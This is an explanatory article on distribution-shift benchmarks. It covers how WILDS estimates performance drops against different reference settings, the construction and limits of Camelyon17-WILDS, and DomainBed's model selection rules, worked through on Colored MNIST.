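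For GlobalWheat, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a real wheat head's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A photo's accuracy is the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, missed heads and false boxes. Koh and colleagues average this accuracy within each imaging session and then across sessions, because sessions in the test set vary from 14 to 200 photos.

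CivilComments tests whether a model treats the mention of a demographic identity as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues take eight identities, such as "female", "Muslim" and "Black", and split the comments that mention each one into toxic and non-toxic. The score is the lowest accuracy on any of these 16 groups. The split reveals when a model is equally accurate on two identities but flags harmless comments about one and misses toxic comments about the other.

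FMoW shows why a worst-region metric can be useful. ERM's average accuracy falls only from 59.7% on images from before 2013 to 53.0% on images from 2016 and later, but its accuracy in Africa falls from 69.1%, one of the two highest among the five regions, to 32.3%. All the other regions stay above 55% on the later images. Africa has few training images, but so does Oceania, where accuracy remains the highest of the five. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period and note that it has a very different mix of building types.

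On PovertyMap, a model's score is the lower of its correlations with actual wealth in urban and rural areas. A model can achieve a high overall correlation mostly by telling towns from villages, because towns in the 23 African countries are richer on average than the countryside. In new countries, ERM's correlation is 0.78 overall but only 0.45 in the lower-scoring type of area, which is usually rural.

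For Amazon, the score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. ERM predicts 71.9% of new reviewers' ratings correctly on average, but its accuracy for individual reviewers ranges from 12% to 100%. Py150 measures accuracy only on class and method names because programmers use code completion mostly for those. If it included all tokens, even easy ones such as punctuation, the drop in new repositories would be 4.9 points instead of 7.5.

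### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the test data

To measure a drop, we need a reference score that says how well the model would have done without the shift. Write $S(A\to B)$ for the score of an ERM model that trains on data from distribution $A$ and faces fresh data from distribution $B$. The out-of-distribution score is then $S(\text{train}\to\text{test})$. The usual reference is $S(\text{train}\to\text{train})$, the score on held-back data from the training domains, which is cheap because it uses the same model. But the difference between the two scores has two parts:

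$$\begin{aligned}S(\text{train}\to\text{train})-S(\text{train}\to\text{test})={}&\big[S(\text{train}\to\text{train})-S(\text{test}\to\text{test})\big]\\&+\big[S(\text{test}\to\text{test})-S(\text{train}\to\text{test})\big]\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is a difference in difficulty. It is positive if the test data are harder even for a model trained on data of the same kind. The second bracket is the loss from training on a different distribution, which is the drop Koh and colleagues want to measure. The comparison should keep the test data the same and change only the training data.

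In Koh and colleagues' example, GlobalWheat, the training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America and Australia. ERM's accuracy is 77.1% on new photos from the European sessions and 51.2% on the test photos, a difference of 25.9 points. Part of this difference could arise because farmers in some places plant wheat more densely, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart whatever the model has trained on. To account for this, they moved half the photos from each test session into the training set, removed the same number of European photos, and tested on the remaining half. This model's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% on the same photos for a model trained only on European ones. The estimated drop is therefore 13.7 points, about half the original estimate.

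Results vary widely between sessions. In one from Kansas, the model with mixed training data reached 73.3% and the European model 48.9%, so the photos were not especially hard, but the shift lowered performance a lot. In one from Arizona, the figures were 34.7% and 16.0%. Those photos have strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves, and even the model trained on photos from the same session did poorly. In a Canadian session, the two models were almost equal, at 78.3% and 77.1%.

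### Five reference settings

The most direct reference is *test-to-test*, which means training and testing on the test distribution. A fair comparison needs as many labelled examples from the test domains as the ordinary training set contains. None of the ten datasets has enough, so Koh and colleagues used this setting only for candidate datasets they rejected. With it, they found that the differences between groups in the police data did not come from a shift.

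The wheat experiment uses the *mixed-to-test* setting, in which some test-domain data replaces part of the training set and the model is tested on the rest of the test-domain data. Koh and colleagues also used this setting for RxRx1, FMoW and PovertyMap. A model trained on the mixture has to fit both distributions, so it may score lower than in test-to-test, and the drop may look too small. But the experiment also shows whether a single model can fit both. On FMoW, the mixed model nearly did, with an average accuracy of 59.0% on the older images and 57.4% on the newer ones.

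The usual comparison, *train-to-train*, uses held-out data from the training domains. Koh and colleagues used it for iWildCam, Py150 and Camelyon17. It is reasonable if the training and test domains are about equally difficult, which is plausible when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. They split iWildCam's cameras and most of Py150's repositories this way, but the argument does not apply to Camelyon17, which has only one test hospital.

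Even with many domains, chance can leave sizeable differences between the sets they are split into. On iWildCam, ERM's macro F1 was 37.4 for the 32 cameras in the validation set and 31.0 for the 48 in the test set, although all of these cameras were new to the model. The scores differ partly because the two sets contain different species. Koh and colleagues expect iWildCam's 16-point drop to persist in a stricter comparison, but they have not run one.

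For CivilComments and Amazon, the reference is the model's average accuracy. The out-of-distribution score is its accuracy on the worst group in CivilComments and for the reviewer at the 10th percentile in Amazon. The groups are too small for a test-to-test comparison. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the CivilComments training data. But a gap from the average could mean either that the model neglects a group or that the group is more difficult. People may disagree more about whether comments on some identities are toxic, and some reviewers may write texts that give little indication of their rating. The police data would also have shown a large gap from the average, and Koh and colleagues rejected them only after a test that they could not run on CivilComments or Amazon.

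Two further results suggest that these gaps are not entirely due to neglected groups. Toxic comments are a minority in CivilComments, and ERM classifies them less accurately than non-toxic ones, whatever they mention. Giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, without using the identities, raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 69.2%.

On Amazon, chance explains some of the gap between the average accuracy of 71.9% and the 10th-percentile reviewer's 53.8%. Each reviewer has only 75 reviews in the test set, so accuracies would vary between reviewers even if the model were equally good for all of them. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th-percentile accuracy would then be 65.4%, which accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points. The shift to new reviewers explains little of the gap, since the 10th-percentile accuracy was only 57.3% even for reviewers in the training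 set.

For OGB-MolPCBA, Koh and colleagues used a *random split*, in which they pooled all the molecules, shuffled them and divided them into training and test sets of the original sizes. They could not use mixed-to-test because each scaffold in the official test set has only one molecule, which cannot be divided between training and test sets. Average precision was 34.4 with the random split and 27.2 with the official one. The true drop is probably larger, because many molecules in the random test set also have scaffolds that are absent from training.

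### RxRx1 with two different references

The biotechnology company Recursion created RxRx1 by running the same experiment in 51 batches. Each batch exposes human cells to 1,139 treatments, most of which suppress a particular gene, and the network has to identify the treatment from a microscope image. Guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Small differences between batches in temperature, humidity or chemical concentration change how the cells look.

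A model trained with ERM on 33 batches correctly classified 29.9% of the images from 14 other batches. The dataset has two images of each well, the small container that holds the cells for one treatment. The training set contains only the first image of each well in the 33 batches, so the second images can serve as a train-to-train reference. The model's accuracy on those second images was 35.9%, so the drop was 6.0 points.

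For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced 14 of the training batches with one image per well from the 14 test batches, and tested on the other image from each well. Accuracy was 39.8%, so the drop is 9.9 points. This stricter comparison increased the drop by more than half because the test batches were easier than the training batches. In GlobalWheat, it roughly halved the drop.

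Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to cell type, but that can explain only part of the 3.9-point gap between the two references. The network does worst on U2OS cells, which make up 3 of the 33 training batches (about 9%) and 1 of the 14 test batches (about 7%). Even if the network failed on every U2OS image and got all the others right, the difference would be only about 2 points, so something else must also make the mixed-to-test score higher.

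The mix of cell types can matter much more in other comparisons. ERM's accuracy was 29.9% on the test batches but only 19.4% on the validation batches, which were equally new to the network but had a larger share of U2OS cells.

Both references may somewhat overestimate performance in a familiar batch, because the network has trained on the other image of the same well and may recognize some peculiarity of that well along with the effect of the treatment.

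An accuracy of 30% is also far below that of the leading entries in a 2019 competition, which were almost perfect on the same batches. Those entries used larger images with six colour channels instead of three, and they combined the two images of each well. Some also exploited the design of the experiment, in which treatments always appear in the same four groups. The competition supplied the labels of the control wells in the test batches, which WILDS withholds so that RxRx1 fits the usual domain generalization setting. A laboratory would normally know which of its wells were controls, so in this respect the benchmark is harder than the real task.

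### The ten drops

These are the results of Koh and colleagues for ERM. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100, except for PovertyMap's correlations.

| Dataset | Reference setting | Reference score | Out-of-distribution score | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
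| OGB-MolPCBA | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The drops in the last column do not rank the shifts by harm, because a point of macro F1 is not equivalent to a point of accuracy, and neither converts into a correlation. The order also depends on the reference setting. FMoW's drop in the table is 16.3 points, compared with 22.9 for Camelyon17, but it would be 26.0 with the train-to-train reference that Koh and colleagues used for Camelyon17. CivilComments has the largest number in the column, but that number is the gap between an average and the minimum over 16 groups, and the minimum would be lower than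 the average even if no group suffered from a shift.

The drops are more useful when considered individually. The four mixed-to-test results are the strongest evidence that a shift causes the loss, because both scores in each comparison come from the same kind of test data. The reference scores are generally slightly low, since Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters and stopping points for performance on new domains and then used the same settings for the reference. For example, choosing them for the training domains would have raised iWildCam's reference from 47.0 to 47.2. Most of these drops remained when they tested CORAL, IRM and Group DRO.

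### The package and the leaderboard

The WILDS *get started* page still lists 2.0.0 as the current version, with the same ten datasets. According to the WILDS home page, version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of them and left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so scores from just before the update remain comparable with later ones. The contact page describes the project as "under active development", but this seems out of date, since an Ecosyste.ms record refreshed in April 2025 shows that the code last changed in January 2024.

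All the datasets except OGB-MolPCBA and CivilComments include held-out data from the training domains, so users can make a train-to-train comparison for their own models. One ERM run on each of the ten datasets takes about 67 hours in total on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. This is far less computation than a full DomainBed study requires, although tuning and repeated runs multiply the total.

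Koh and colleagues planned a main leaderboard ranking for training methods that use the standard data and default networks, and a second ranking for submissions that use other networks or additional training data. In July 2021, the Stanford AI Lab reported that Fish, a method that encourages the gradients from different domains to point in the same direction, led on several datasets.

Larger networks later scored much higher. An unofficial list, Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, includes a December 2022 result for a fine-tuning method called FLYP, with a macro F1 of 46.0 on new cameras. On the same list, ERM with a similarly large network scores 41.4, which is 10.4 points above the ERM score in the table, even though it uses no special method for distribution shift. FLYP's score almost equals the table's reference of 47.0, but that reference belongs to a much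 smaller network. To measure how much of the drop remains, one would also have to test the larger network on new photos from the training cameras.

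## Camelyon17 and the hospital held out for testing

The CAMELYON17 challenge was a medical competition in which every hospital contributed to both the training and the test data. Koh and colleagues turned a small part of its slides into a distribution-shift benchmark by dividing them by hospital. They also replaced the competition's task, staging a patient's cancer, with the much simpler task of labelling small patches.

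### The CAMELYON17 challenge

Breast cancer that spreads usually reaches the lymph nodes in the armpit first. Surgeons remove the nodes into which the tumour drains, and a laboratory cuts thin sections from them and stains these with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin. A pathologist then searches the sections for tumour cells. The search is slow, and small deposits are easy to miss. Bandi, Geessink and colleagues organized the Camelyon17 competition to automate it, and held the competition alongside an imaging conference in Melbourne in 2017. They describe the competition in *From detection of individual metastases to classification of lymph node status* (2018).

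The slides came from two hospitals in Nijmegen, one in Utrecht, one in Arnhem and a pathology laboratory in Hengelo, which WILDS counts as a fifth hospital. Each centre supplied five slides from each of 40 patients, for a total of 1,000 slides. Half of each centre's patients went into the training data and half into the test data, so each set had 100 patients. Participants could also train on 399 slides from the previous year's competition, CAMELYON16, which involved only two of the centres.

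The patients in Camelyon17 were artificial. Bandi and colleagues assembled each one from the slides of five people at the same centre, because it would have been almost impossible to find similar numbers of real patients at each stage in several hospitals.

An algorithm had to assign each patient to one of five stages, which depend on the size of the tumour deposits and the number of nodes that contain them. A *macro-metastasis* is more than 2 mm across. A *micro-metastasis* is smaller, but is either larger than 0.2 mm or has more than 200 cells. Anything smaller counts as *isolated tumour cells*. According to the CAMELYON17 website, a node with only isolated tumour cells does not count as positive, but pathologists must report the cells if they find nothing larger.

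The score was a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of patients at true stage $i$ whom the algorithm puts at stage $j$, and $e_{ij}$ the number we would expect if its answers had the same totals but no relation to the truth. Then

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,n_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

The score is 1 for perfect staging and 0 for chance agreement. An error of two stages counts four times as much as an error of one. The winning entry, from the South Korean company Lunit, scored 0.90. It staged 76 of the 100 test patients correctly and was wrong by more than one stage for five. It was weakest on isolated tumour cells, correctly classifying only 11.4% of the slides on which these were the largest finding.

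The training slides came from all five centres, so a network could learn the colours of each centre's slides and did not have to work at a new hospital.

### From 50 slides to 455,954 patches

For most slides, the organizers provided only a label for the largest deposit. Labelling a patch requires knowing where the tumour is on the slide, and only 50 of the 1,000 slides, ten from each centre, come with tumour outlines. Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018), in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, report that a pathologist and four other experienced observers drew these outlines, and that another observer or a pathology resident checked each slide. The observers could consult a neighbouring section with a different stain that makes metastases easy to identify.

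All 50 slides contain tumour. The largest deposit is a macro-metastasis on 17 of them, a micro-metastasis on another 17 and isolated tumour cells on the remaining 16. Koh and colleagues cut the slides into patches.

1. Take the slide at a quarter of its full resolution in each direction, so that one pixel covers about a thousandth of a millimetre.
2. Cut out squares of 96 by 96 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds, but their central squares of 32 by 32 pixels do not overlap.
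3. Label a patch "tumour" if at least one pixel of its central square lies in tumour tissue.
4. Label a patch "normal" if its central square contains no tumour and at least 20% of the square is tissue. An automatic threshold separates tissue from the empty background. Discard all other patches.
5. Keep every tumour patch. The exception is one slide with more tumour patches than normal ones, where random tumour patches are dropped until the numbers are equal.
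6. Pick normal patches at random so that each hospital and each split has as many normal patches as tumour patches.

The label depends only on the central square, and the 32-pixel border shows the network some of the surrounding tissue. A patch is positive if even one of the 1,024 pixels in the centre is tumour, and normal if none is, even when its border is full of tumour. Labels at the edge of a tumour therefore depend on exactly where the observer drew its outline.

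| Split | Source | Slides | Patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| In-distribution validation | the same three hospitals | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| Out-of-distribution validation | fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 |

The fourth and fifth hospitals have the same number of slides, but the fifth has more than twice as many patches because its slides contain more tumour and the balancing step adds a normal patch for each tumour patch.

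The in-distribution validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and many share pixels with them because neighbouring patches overlap. ERM's accuracy on these validation patches is 93.2%, but it would probably be somewhat lower on a new patient's slide from the same hospital. Koh and colleagues did not provide an in-distribution test set because in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

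### The choice of test hospital

Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive, not because models did badly on it. If colour is the main difference between hospitals, though, a network trained elsewhere is also likely to do badly at the hospital that looks most unusual. The test score is therefore closer to what a developer should expect at a difficult hospital than at a typical new one.

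ERM averages 84.9% accuracy over ten seeds at the fourth hospital, 14.6 points higher than at the fifth. Some of that difference comes from how Koh and colleagues trained the network. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and penalty on large weights, trained for up to five passes over the data, and kept the settings and stopping point with the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital, which tends to inflate the accuracy reported there. Even so, they conclude that the choice of hospital can make a large difference to measured performance.

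Both results also vary considerably between runs, which a single average doesn't show. The standard deviation over the ten seeds was 5.2 points on the training hospitals, 3.1 at the fourth hospital and 6.4 at the fifth. The spread is probably smallest at the fourth hospital because each run stopped when it did best there.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the network's 70.3% accuracy at the test hospital is only 20.3 points better than guessing. On the training hospitals' slides it was 43.2 points better, so its advantage over guessing fell by more than half.

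### Two estimates of the drop

The usual figure for the drop is 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 points. Like any train-to-train figure, it includes differences in difficulty, as well as the effect of moving from familiar slides to new ones, which would lower accuracy even without a change of hospital.

Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test comparison, which avoids both problems. They moved one randomly chosen slide from the test hospital into the training set, trained ten networks on the enlarged set, and tested them on the other nine slides. Accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 71.0% on the same nine slides for networks trained without any data from the test hospital. This puts the drop at 11.9 points, about half the first estimate.

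Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain this difference. The standard deviations over seeds were 9.8 and 6.3 points, so the 11.9-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points. But all ten runs with mixed data apparently used the same extra slide, so the standard error does not include variation from the choice of slide. A slide with a different stain intensity or more varied tissue could have helped more or less.

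The estimated drop of 11.9 points is probably too low. The one slide added from the test hospital supplied about 5,000 patches, or 6% of the test patches. The test hospital therefore made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set and had little influence on ERM's average loss. A single slide also shows only a little of how staining and tissue vary at the hospital. With more slides from the test hospital, the 82.9% would presumably have risen, which would have increased the estimated drop. Koh and colleagues added only one because they needed the rest to measure accuracy reliably.

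Apart from chance, 11.9 is a reasonable lower limit. As an upper limit, 22.9 would be too small if the test hospital's patches were easier than those from the training hospitals, and ruling that out would require a network trained on many more slides from the test hospital.

The second experiment is more practically relevant to a hospital that wants to use such a detector, because outlining the tumour on a single local slide raised average accuracy by 11.9 points with no new training method. However, the spread between seeds was 9.8 points, so some of the networks trained with the extra slide still did much worse than the average of 82.9%.

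### Two leaderboard tracks

Pathologists and engineers knew about stain variation long before WILDS and have two kinds of remedy for it. *Stain augmentation* randomly changes the colours of the training images so that the network learns not to depend on them. *Stain normalization* converts all images to a standard colouring. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which stain augmentation closed the performance gap between hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides.

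A researcher could therefore get a high score on Camelyon17-WILDS by using what is already known about tissue slides, without any progress on distribution shifts in general. To keep these two things apart, Koh and colleagues planned two leaderboard tracks:

- In the first track, submissions may not use colour-specific techniques such as colour augmentation, and they must train the network from scratch.
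- In the second track, submissions may use colour augmentation, stain normalization and networks pretrained on ImageNet or other data.

The first track uses stain variation as a stand-in for shifts that nobody knows how to describe in advance. A method that learns from three hospitals that colour is unreliable, without being told so, might also work when the unreliable feature is one that no engineer has thought of. A method that changes the colours because its designer knew about staining gives no reason to expect this.

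But the first track excludes techniques that almost everyone in the field uses. Bandi and colleagues describe twelve of the algorithms submitted to the challenge. Seven varied the colours of the training patches, two used stain normalization and eight started from a pretrained network. Only one did none of these things, and it finished tenth. Because the 70.3% for ERM follows the first track's rules, it is a baseline for research and not an estimate of how a competently built pathology system would do at a new hospital.

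DomainBed's standard procedure for natural images uses a pretrained network and random colour changes, which would break both rules of the first track. A Camelyon17 score obtained this way belongs in the second track, even if the training method itself is unrelated to staining.

### Why ten seeds

For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues ask for results from ten random seeds, compared with three for most of the other datasets. If runs have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the standard error of their average is 3.7 points with three runs and 2.0 with ten. Even with ten runs, a difference of only a few points between two methods may be due to chance.

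The runs behind these numbers used the same hyperparameters and data and differed only in their random choices. Koh and colleagues plotted each run's accuracy at the fourth hospital against its accuracy at the fifth, and accuracy varied far more at the fifth. Some networks did well at every hospital, but the training and validation data did not reliably show which ones.

Camelyon17 is convenient for trying out ideas because one ERM run takes about two hours on a V100 graphics processor. Among the other WILDS datasets, only GlobalWheat is as fast. The WILDS *get started* page still advises against developing a method on Camelyon17 alone, because of the variation between seeds.

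### Patches instead of patients

Koh and colleagues had good reasons to simplify the task. A slide has billions of pixels, and a slide-level score depends on many decisions besides the choice of training method. (Koh and colleagues give the size as about 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, but the organizers' figure is ten times larger in each direction, which fits the pixel size and the dimensions of a glass slide.) With small balanced patches, researchers who know nothing about pathology can train a model within hours. However, patch accuracy is weak evidence of whether a system would stage patients correctly.

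Bandi and colleagues report that teams in the challenge first classified patches, then turned the predictions into a map of likely tumour for each slide. Most then measured the suspicious areas and gave those measurements to a second classifier, which labelled the slide. Some deleted very small areas to avoid false alarms. Teams usually derived a patient's stage from the slide labels using fixed rules. Scattered errors on single patches may disappear in this process, but a cluster of errors can look like a metastasis.

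Patch accuracy also gives the most weight to large tumours, which are the easiest to detect. A round metastasis 2 mm across covers about 3,300 of the central squares that determine the labels, while a deposit 0.2 mm across covers about 33. At each of the five centres, three or four of the ten outlined slides contain a macro-metastasis, and these slides probably supply most of the tumour patches. Isolated tumour cells were the main difficulty in the challenge, but a network could miss all of them with little change in its average accuracy.

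The 85,054 test patches are also not independent samples, because they come from ten slides and patches from one slide share the same stain, scan and patient. A few slides with large tumours can determine much of the score. More patches from those slides would make the estimate of performance on them more precise but would add almost no information about other patients at that hospital.

### The artificial balance

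Half of the patches in each split contain tumour, whereas most tissue in a laboratory is healthy. Litjens and colleagues note that the vast majority of the lymph nodes removed in this procedure have no metastases. They deliberately selected more slides with tumour, and Camelyon17-WILDS goes further by including only slides with tumour.

Suppose a detector is right on 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones. On the balanced benchmark, 90% of the patches it flags contain tumour. If only 1% of patches contained tumour, its accuracy would still be 90%, but only about 8% of the flagged patches would contain tumour. A piece of healthy lymph node 7 mm square yields about 52,000 patches, and a detector that is right on 95% of them still wrongly flags 2,600.

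Bandi and colleagues found that the best algorithms mistook a nerve, and a fragment of breast tissue that had contaminated a slide, for metastases. They suspect that such cases are too rare in the training data for a network to learn them. The 50 outlined slides will contain few, and the random selection of normal patches removes some of these.

Average accuracy over balanced classes also does not show which kind of error the network makes. A network with a test accuracy of 70.3% could be right on about 70% of each class, in which case it has partly lost the ability to tell the classes apart. It could also find every tumour but call 59% of normal patches tumour, perhaps because the new hospital's healthy tissue has a colour that the network associates with tumours. In that case it might need only a different decision threshold.

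Balancing also removes real differences between hospitals in the share of slides with tumour, which varies because some hospitals see older or sicker patients than others. This makes Camelyon17-WILDS easier for CORAL and DANN, which work less well when that share differs between hospitals.

### One hospital as the test

A test at one new hospital cannot show how accuracy varies between new hospitals. Koh and colleagues write that the gold standard in medicine is to test a model on independent data from a different hospital, and that their own results show even this may not be enough. If the fourth and fifth hospitals had swapped roles, the reported drop in accuracy would probably have been much smaller. Holding out each hospital in turn, as DomainBed does with its domains, would give five results and show this variation better, although each result would still be based on ten slides.

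The five centres are also fairly similar. All are in the Netherlands and used the same two dyes. Bandi and colleagues scanned the slides from both Nijmegen hospitals and from Arnhem on one machine at Radboud University Medical Center, while Utrecht and Hengelo used scanners from two other manufacturers. Switching hospitals therefore sometimes changes only the staining laboratory and sometimes changes the scanner too, but the hospital label doesn't distinguish the two cases.

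Koh and colleagues list several differences that could matter elsewhere, including patients' ages and backgrounds and the frequency of cancer subtypes. With ten slides per hospital, the dataset can't measure their separate effects. It is better suited to its narrower purpose of testing whether a method can learn from three hospitals to ignore differences in staining.

### The Camelyon+ corrections

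Every patch label comes from the outlines, so errors in the outlines become errors in the benchmark. Litjens and colleagues inspected slides on which the best challenge algorithms disagreed with the official label, and corrected 3 of the 1,399 slide labels from the two competitions. This check covered the labels of whole slides, so it would not have found an outline that was in the wrong place or missed one of several metastases.

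Pathologists later re-examined all 1,399 slides for *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024) and removed 49. Of these, 26 showed tissue changes from earlier treatment, such as dead cells or scars, and 12 were partly out of focus. The rest had poor staining, other quality problems or areas that might or might not be cancer. Ling and colleagues describe many of the original tumour outlines as inaccurate. They corrected these and outlined the tumours on slides that had no outlines. The resulting dataset, Camelyon+, has 1,350 slides, the same number given in the journal version, *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (2025).

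We have no count of how many of the 50 slides in WILDS were affected by the removals or the corrections, but the published numbers allow a rough estimate for the removals. All 50 are among the challenge's 500 training slides, from which Ling and colleagues removed eight. If those eight were a random sample of the 500, we would expect fewer than one to be in WILDS. If all eight contained tumour, as 182 of the training slides do, we would expect about two.

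The corrected outlines are more likely to matter. Only 209 slides in the two competitions had outlines to correct, and 50 of those are in WILDS, so the "many" inaccurate outlines very likely include some from WILDS. The WILDS labels predate the corrections. Ling and colleagues have published their outlines, so someone could cut the 50 slides into patches again and count how many labels change.

Their own experiments don't answer this question, because the classifiers they tested learn from slide labels and never use the outlines. They trained twelve kinds of slide classifier on the original and the cleaned CAMELYON17 data. For their top-ranked method, the area under the curve (a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases) changed by less than one point with each of three pretrained networks.

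The accuracies in WILDS put a rough limit on how many labels are wrong at random, because no network could agree with such a set of labels more often than the labels were right. ERM's 93.2% implies that at most about 7% of the labels at the training hospitals are randomly wrong, and the 82.9% from the mixed experiment allows up to about 17% at the test hospital. Consistent errors, such as outlines always drawn too wide, could be more common, because a network can learn to reproduce them. If the outlines at the test hospital were worse than the others, some of the 22.9-point drop would come from bad labels instead of the change of hospital. The 11.9-point estimate is less affected, because both sets of networks were scored against the same labels on the same nine slides.

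## Choosing a model when the test domain is hidden

A DomainBed experiment trains networks with 20 combinations of hyperparameters and saves each network at different stages of training. Each saved state, called a *checkpoint*, is a candidate, but only one candidate gets a test score. Choosing that candidate is called *model selection*, and on some datasets this choice changes the score more than the training method does.

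### Why a method needs a selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. They start from a developer's need to choose between candidate models by comparing them on labelled data that was not used to train them. In ordinary machine learning this is easy, because the developer can set aside part of the data, which has the same distribution as the test data.

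In domain generalization, the developer has no labelled data from the test domain. Using such data in an experiment would leak information about the test domain, and a developer with enough of it could train on that domain directly. The validation data must therefore come from other domains. A high validation score is a reason to expect a high test score only if the domains resemble each other in the right way, so every selection rule assumes something about how domains are related.

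Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no selection rule can always pick the better checkpoint without an assumption about the test domain. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers for the same image. Two test domains could each consist only of that image, one labelled with the first checkpoint's answer and the other with the second's. The training data are the same for both, so a rule that never sees the test domain behaves the same way in both and can't always be right. Real test domains are not this extreme, but excluding the extreme ones already makes an assumption about the test domain.

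Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that whoever proposes a method should also say how to select a model, since otherwise part of what the method assumes is missing. A selection rule shared by all methods, like those DomainBed applies to every algorithm, can contradict a method's own assumption. For example, IRM assumes that some features that predict well in the training domains will fail elsewhere, but a rule that rewards accuracy in the training domains favours networks that use those features.

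Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think incomplete methods can still be useful as stepping stones. They suggest selecting models for these methods on the test domain, provided that researchers clearly label the results and state how they limited access to the test data.

### Three selection rules

Take PACS again, with sketches as the hidden test domain.

In *training-domain validation*, researchers hold back 20% of the photographs, paintings and cartoons and pick the network with the highest accuracy on them. The method needs no extra training, but it assumes that the test domain has a similar distribution to the training domains.

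*Held-out-domain validation*, in DomainBed's version, leaves out each training domain in turn. If the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, the developer trains three networks for each combination of hyperparameters, each on two of the domains, and scores each network on the domain it wasn't trained on. The developer then uses the combination with the best average score to train a final network on all three domains. The developer uses sketches, the test domain, only to measure how well this final network does.

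This rule assumes that all the domains, including the hidden one, are like random draws from a larger population of domains. It also assumes that settings that work well with two training domains will work well with three.

WILDS uses fixed validation domains that are in neither the training data nor the test data, such as Camelyon17's fourth hospital. This is simpler than leaving out each training domain in turn. *OoD-Bench* (2021) does the same, partly because leaving out each domain takes a lot of compute when there are many.

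*Oracle selection* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. DomainBed allows each algorithm 20 queries of the test domain, one per combination of hyperparameters, and each query must use the final checkpoint. Because of these limits, an oracle score can be too low as well as too high. On Office-Home, for example, ERM scores 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% with training-domain validation, which can stop training early. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, but it gives some indication of how much a better selection rule could improve accuracy. *WOODS* (2022), a set of time-series benchmarks, adds a variant that uses training-domain data to choose a checkpoint within each run, then queries the test domain once per run.

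Under subpopulation shift, a developer can validate on the worst domain, but *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that this requires knowing which group each validation example belongs to. It therefore counts as oracle selection for a method that is supposed to work without group labels.

### Colored MNIST worked through

In Colored MNIST, the selection rule decides which method wins. Arjovsky and colleagues built each domain in three steps:

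1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Colour the digit red if its label is now 1 and green if it is 0, then switch the colour with probability $p$.

(DomainBed's description has blue instead of green.) The probability $p$ is 10% in one domain, 20% in another and 90% in the third. Because of the flips in step 2, a digit's shape agrees with its label only 75% of the time, so no network that ignores colour can be expected to do better. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour, which makes it easy to calculate how accurate each bit is on its own.

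| Domain | Accuracy of following colour | Accuracy of following shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ = 10% | 90% | 75% |
| $p$ = 20% | 80% | 75% |
| $p$ = 90% | 10% | 75% |

Suppose the third domain is hidden. In the other two combined, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. Using both does not improve accuracy, because on the 32.5% of images where they disagree, colour is still right about 65% of the time. ERM therefore learns to always follow colour, which is the most accurate policy on its training data but is right only 10% of the time in the hidden domain.

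In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the hidden one, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% in the hidden domain, so IRM came fairly close to ignoring colour.

These are DomainBed's results from July 2020, in per cent:

| Hidden domain | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, held-out-domain validation | IRM, held-out-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
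| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ = 10% | 72.7 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| $p$ = 20% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| $p$ = 90% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

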